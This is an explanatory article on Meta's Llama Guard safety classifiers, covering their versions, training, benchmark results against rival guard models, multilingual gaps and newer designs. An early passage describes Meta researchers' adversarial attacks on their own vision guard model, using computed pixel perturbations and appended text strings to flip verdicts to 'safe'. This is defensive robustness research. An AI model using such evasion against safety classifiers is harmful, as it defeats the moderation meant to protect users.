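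The model classified answers far better than prompts, with an F1 of 0.938 for answers and 0.733 for prompts, and it missed 38% of the unsafe prompts. Chi and colleagues' explanation is that users often don't make clear which object in a picture they mean, and they recommend checking the answer in such cases. The model beat GPT-4o on both tasks. However, GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify, and the researchers counted each refusal as "unsafe", which probably added to GPT-4o's false positives.

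Chi and colleagues also attacked their own model. Because anyone can download the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an image will push the verdict toward "safe". Changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 raised the share of harmful prompts that passed from 21% to 70%. On a separate set of text-only prompts, adding a calculated string of text raised the share from 4% to 72%. The same image changes had less effect on the classification of answers, raising the share of harmful answers that passed from 6% to 22%. These tests used only 100 conversations each and gave the attacker more knowledge than most would have, but the results still support Chi and colleagues' advice to check both prompts and answers.

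The licence terms in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* gave no rights to the model to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they could use products that contained it.

By then a developer who wanted both image support and good language coverage needed two guard models. Llama Guard 4, released on April 29, 2025, provides both. It also accepts several images at once, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Hugging Face's copy of Meta's model card. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a "mixture of experts" model. In each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers, one block of parameters processes every token, and a router also sends each token to one of sixteen other blocks. Meta deleted the router and those sixteen blocks, then fine-tuned the remaining model for safety classification. It runs on a single graphics processor.

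The full results are in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's measurements on chatbots' answers:

- In English, recall was 69%, the false positive rate 11% and F1 61%. F1 was eight points higher than for Llama Guard 3.
- Across seven other languages, recall was 43% and F1 51%, the same F1 as before.
- With one image, recall was 41% and F1 38%, a gain of eight points in F1.
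- With several images, recall was 61% and F1 52%, a gain of 17 points. The older vision model received only the last image, so it could hardly have done well.

These numbers look much worse than the earlier ones. They imply an F1 of 0.53 for Llama Guard 3 in English, where its own model card reported 0.939. Meta used a different test set and, except when testing other languages, weighted every category equally, so rare and difficult categories counted as much as common ones. Meta published neither the test nor the results by category, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the weighting and how much from harder examples. The low recall still matters to developers, because on this test Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the unsafe answers in languages other than English.

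Meta hoped that a common taxonomy would make guard models easier to compare. A year later, it left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 results, saying that their policies usually differed from its own.

SecurityWeek reported that Meta announced Llama Guard 4 together with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate tool for the prompt injection attacks that Willison had worried about. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two very small classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that label text as benign or malicious. Llama Guard 4 instead sorts content by subject.

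### Who worked on the later versions

Inan is an author of only the first Llama Guard paper. Igor Fedorov is the first author of the paper on the compressed phone model and one of its five core contributors. Jianfeng Chi is the first author of the vision paper and led that work with three other core contributors. Chi also co-wrote the original paper, as did Kartikeya Upasani, a senior contributor to the vision model.

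Meta credits Llama Guard 2 to the "Llama Team" without naming individuals, and its model cards for Llama Guard 3-8B, 3-1B and 4 name no authors either. Inan may have contributed to any of these four models, but there is no public evidence of it. Inan is listed as a Llama 4 contributor, but that list covers a much larger project and doesn't show whether Inan worked on any of them.

### Where Llama Guard stands in December 2026

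Llama Guard 4 is still the newest version. A search found no later release or open successor from Meta, and the menu on Meta's developer site lists no newer guard model, although it includes the company's newer Muse models. Meta calls Llama Guard 4 "our latest safeguard model" and recommends it as a replacement for the 8B and vision versions of Llama Guard 3, while the 1B version remains useful on phones and similar devices.

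Meta has moved its main effort from Llama to Muse. It returned to open weights on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) covers the release in detail but mentions no accompanying guard model.

Meta still uses separate safety classifiers in its own products. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can read a user's email and run programs. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), an "independent set of models and classifiers" inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. This arrangement resembles the one that Inan and colleagues proposed, but no source found states that these classifiers descend from Llama Guard, and input and output checks are now too common for the resemblance to show that they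 do.

A developer can still run Llama Guard 4 beside Muse Glimmer, because a guard model does not need to share the chatbot's architecture. However, Llama Guard 4 reads only text and images, while Muse Glimmer accepts video. Muse Glimmer can also operate many kinds of tools, but Llama Guard 4's only category written for tool use covers code interpreters.

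## What tests by Meta and by others found

When Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, it was more accurate than the established moderation services on Meta's own data and about as accurate as the best of them on public data. Outsiders have since tested the later versions against newer rivals. Most found that Llama Guard rarely flags harmless text but misses a lot of harmful text, and that several rivals catch more.

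### The 2023 comparison

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. For each dataset, they gave Llama Guard that dataset's categories and short descriptions. The other two tools could use only their own categories, so the researchers took the highest category score as the overall score. The results in AUPRC were:

| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
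|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, chatbot answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The second comparison, at fixed thresholds, included GPT-4 and Azure's service. On Meta's user messages, the results were:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
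| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 |
| OpenAI | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 |
| Perspective | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 |

GPT-4 missed about 5% of the unsafe messages and Llama Guard missed about 14%, but GPT-4 raised many more false alarms. The false positive rates were roughly 35% for GPT-4 and 11% for Llama Guard, if the test set has the same share of unsafe messages as Meta's whole collection. On chatbots' answers, Llama Guard had higher precision and recall than GPT-4.

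The F1 of 0.389 makes OpenAI's service look worse than it was. The service ranked messages fairly well, with an AUPRC of 0.764, so the threshold of 0.5 was probably much too high for it. A lower threshold would have caught more unsafe messages, with some loss of precision.

Meta's test set also strongly favoured Llama Guard because its examples came from the same source as the model's training data, and the same red team had labelled both under the same policy. That policy included subjects the other tools were not built to detect. OpenAI's service, for example, had no category for weapons, and its AUPRC for guns and illegal weapons was 0.035, compared with 0.798 for Llama Guard. The recall figures for all five tools are also consistent with a test set containing just 35 messages about weapons, of which OpenAI's service caught two. Violence and hate make a fairer comparison because both tools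 covered them and the test set had plenty of examples. Llama Guard still led there, with an AUPRC of 0.857 to 0.666.

The method for scoring individual categories favoured Llama Guard's rivals. Llama Guard had to distinguish unsafe messages in each category from all other messages, both safe and unsafe. For the rivals, the researchers removed the unsafe messages from other categories, which made the task easier. Inan and colleagues warned that this could produce optimistic scores for the rivals. It did not affect the overall results.

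Inan and colleagues reasonably described Llama Guard's scores on Meta's data as evidence of "a very high ceiling" for a guard model that enforces the policy it was trained on. The public datasets are a better basis for comparing Llama Guard with its rivals, and on those it was roughly equal to OpenAI's service.

### What the later versions catch and miss

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models, including five Llama Guard models. Most of the researchers are from universities, and two list the company Virtue AI as an affiliation. The team took rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance and law. They then used language models to write unsafe examples that broke a rule and safe examples on the same subject that followed it.

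On social media policies, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.62 to 0.66, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for Azure's service and 0.21 to 0.26 for OpenAI's newer moderation service. These results are good independent support for the 2023 argument that a language model with a broad policy suits the job better than the commercial moderation services. Other open models did better still. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.74 to 0.76 and caught at least 85% of the unsafe examples, while Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60%.

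Llama Guard improved between versions on the same test. Its average F1 on the policy of Instagram, which Meta owns, rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for version 4. The score for misinformation rose most, from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 with version 3 and fell to 0.734 with version 4.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) report a much lower recall in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The researchers, from the company Domyn, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the unsafe prompts and came twelfth. The best model, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 84%. The paper's results table lists Llama Guard 4's precision as 78.5%, but the confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong verdicts, implies about 60%.

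Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it missed many more implicit harms than explicit ones. Their results by category don't fit that explanation very well. Llama Guard 4 caught about 81% of the prompts about violence and self-harm but only 12% of those with profanity, which a keyword filter would find easily. A better explanation is that Meta's default policy doesn't prohibit swearing. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe labels came from automatic toxicity scores by Perspective API, a tool that Inan and colleagues had considered a poor fit for chatbots. Much of the low recall therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as unsafe. That disagreement can't explain all of it, because Llama Guard 4 also caught only 33% of the hate speech and 30% of the sexual content, and Meta's policy covers both.

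The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares the team's own model with Llama Guard. Across seven public sets of English prompts, average F1 was 0.794 for Llama Guard 3-8B, 0.759 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.900 for the largest Qwen3Guard. The scoring helped Qwen3Guard. It has a third label, "controversial", which a developer can treat as either safe or unsafe, and the team counted whichever setting scored better on each dataset. With one setting throughout, its average would have been about 0.86, which is still a substantial lead.

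Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.97 on HarmBench, two datasets of plainly dangerous requests. It did much worse on the real conversations in ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.513. A developer who tests a guard model only with obvious requests will therefore overestimate its performance.

Llama Guard 3-8B also beat Llama Guard 4 in the Qwen Team's test on English answers, by 0.707 to 0.675. In Meta's own test, version 4 was eight points ahead in English. Meta recommends replacing the 8B model with version 4, but the outside evidence doesn't show that version 4 is a general upgrade for text. A developer who doesn't need image support has reason to test both.

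### False positives

Llama Guard's main advantage is that it seldom flags harmless content. The developers of a competing guard model tested Llama Guard 4 and other models on 72,229 items from 21 public datasets in six languages, and published the results in *Exstill* (2026), a paper mainly about a specialised computer chip. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless items, the lowest rate in the comparison. The developers' own four-billion-parameter model flagged 9.8%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

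Llama Guard 4's low rate came with a lower F1 in English, 13 to 15 points below that of the developers' own model. A lower threshold would catch some of the text it missed. Kang and colleagues compared only the models' verdicts, partly because several commercial services provide no usable scores, so their results don't show how much a better threshold would help.

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should come first because a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a crisis service or a product for children, but it is less convincing for a general chatbot, where almost all messages are harmless and frequent false alarms could lead the operator to turn the guard model off.

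### Languages other than English

Version 4 seems to have lost ground in other languages. The Qwen Team tested guard models on a public set of chatbots' answers in several languages and obtained these F1 scores:

| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.697 | 0.664 | 0.784 |
| French | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.768 |
| Italian | 0.664 | 0.533 | 0.767 |
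| Spanish | 0.672 | 0.553 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 0.628 | 0.560 | 0.766 |
| Arabic | 0.626 | 0.468 | 0.772 |

Llama Guard 3-8B scored about three points lower in French, Italian or Spanish than in English, while Llama Guard 4 scored 11 to 13 points lower. Meta reported that the two versions had the same F1 as each other outside English, but it did not publish the test set.

These results come from a rival, but academic researchers found a similar gap. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same public dataset and measured an F1 of 0.63 for Llama Guard 3-8B and 0.49 for Llama Guard 4. Across six multilingual benchmarks, the two versions averaged 0.60 and 0.55, while Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 0.69 and PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model trained for 17 languages, averaged 0.77. Zhao and colleagues' own guard model came first with 0.82, so they too had some interest in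 the outcome.

### Unfamiliar policies

*BabelSafe*, by Zhao and colleagues, introduces a test of the same name based on AI regulations and official guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted the rules in their original languages, and language models wrote examples that broke or followed them. The team kept an example only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label. In spot checks, people agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average.

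On the simplest requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of violations and wrongly flagged 4% of safe requests. When the researchers rewrote the requests to sound like ordinary professional or official inquiries, it caught 16%. It did worst on chatbots' answers near the boundary of a rule, where it flagged 3% of the unsafe answers and 13% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard-8B also caught only 3% of these unsafe answers.

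OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text by a policy that the developer writes, caught 94% of violations in the simplest requests but also flagged 27% of the safe ones. The comparison is uneven because Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard and their own larger model the exact rule at issue with each example, but did not do this for Llama Guard. A company would normally have to supply its whole policy, because it does not know in advance which rule a message might break. The test shows that Meta's general policy is a poor substitute for local rules, but it doesn't show how well Llama Guard would apply those rules if it had them.

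Kang and colleagues found a similar weakness in specialist fields. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.06 on rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 0.05 on rules from the EU's AI Act. Missing categories can't fully explain the GDPR result, because Llama Guard has had a privacy category since version 2, which scored 0.64 on the same rules.

Llama Guard 4's results for legal practice are worse than its F1 of 0.57 suggests. It caught 66% of the unsafe examples, but the two figures together imply that only about half of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Flagging examples at random would have been about as precise, because half of all the examples were unsafe. A law firm would learn little from its warnings.

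Crafted input can also deceive guard models, a weakness that Inan and colleagues acknowledged in Llama Guard from the start.

### Use in products and research

There is little public evidence of how many products use Llama Guard. The Qwen Team described guard models of this kind as "widely adopted", without giving figures. NVIDIA and the hosting service Featherless AI list versions of Llama Guard, which shows only that customers can run the model. A search found no confirmation that the largest cloud platforms rely on it, and Microsoft and Amazon sell their own guardrail services.

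Its influence on research is much easier to see. Inan and colleagues hoped that Llama Guard would become a "strong baseline" for better tools, and all the outside tests described above include it for comparison. The design has also spread. Qwen3Guard takes input with essentially the same parts as Llama Guard's and also writes its verdict as text.

Researchers also use Llama Guard as an automatic judge of other models, as MLCommons did in its trial benchmark. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) show in *SalamahBench* that results can vary greatly with the choice of judge. They sent 8,270 harmful prompts to three Arabic language models, each prompt in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and had three guard models judge the replies. Llama Guard 4 labelled 8.8% of the replies from one model, Karnak 1, as unsafe. PolyGuard labelled 0.8% unsafe, and Qwen3Guard 9.1%, or 19.8% if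 "controversial" replies counted as unsafe.

PolyGuard's low figure was clearly wrong, because it caught only 6.7% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe. Llama Guard 4's figure of 8.8% may well also be too low, given how much it missed in the Qwen Team's Arabic test. But it ranked the three Arabic models in the same order as Qwen3Guard did, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them gives harmful answers.

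Abdelnasser and colleagues left specialised advice out of their test. Under the MLCommons rules, such advice can be safe if it tells the user to consult a professional, and the researchers did not think current guard models could check for this reliably. Meta's default policy for Llama Guard includes this category.

### Criticism and newer designs

The Qwen Team criticised existing guard models for offering only "safe" and "unsafe", when products differ in how strict they need to be. Its "controversial" label helped on datasets with unusually strict or lenient rules. For example, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.711 on ToxicChat without the label, and 0.809 with the label and the lenient setting. Llama Guard's adjustable threshold could arguably serve the same purpose, but the Qwen Team did not compare the new label with an adjusted threshold. The label is easier to use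 than a score that the developer first has to calibrate.

The Qwen Team also objected that guard models such as Llama Guard are designed to judge complete answers. Chatbots display their answers word by word, so a user may read something harmful before the guard model checks it. A second type of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the chatbot produces it, though the team acknowledges that this type is somewhat less accurate than the ordinary one.

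*Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, presents a three-billion-parameter guard model and argues that most others have their categories built into their weights, so that a new policy requires retraining. Llama Guard has taken its policy as input since 2023, so the claim is wrong about its design. It is closer to the truth about how the model behaves, because Llama Guard 3 did very poorly on the custom policies of Hoover and colleagues, and Meta recommends retraining for unusual rules.

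With Shieldstral, the developer writes a question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and the model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Llama Guard's score works the same way with "safe" and "unsafe". The two models differ more in their training. For Shieldstral, Mistral wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. A model can't learn to tell such policies apart from a text's general subject alone, which the first Llama Guard may have relied on.

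In Mistral's own tests, as reported in eesel AI's *Shieldstral review*, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard both had an overall F1 of 0.849 on 13 text benchmarks, compared with 0.691 for Llama Guard 4. The Qwen Team's results point in the same direction. But an average over general safety tests doesn't show how well a model follows an unusual policy.

In the test by Harsh and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a custom policy, caught only 25% of unsafe prompts, fewer than Llama Guard 4. It had done well when Zhao and colleagues supplied the exact rule, so its performance may depend heavily on the policy the developer writes. The developer therefore has to test the policy as well as the model.

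Like Llama Guard, these newer models have open weights, which the moderation services of 2023 lacked. In Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, a post for a group that promotes open safety tools, Mistral argues that such tools should "run where you run, governed by your policy". Inan and colleagues made much the same argument in 2023.
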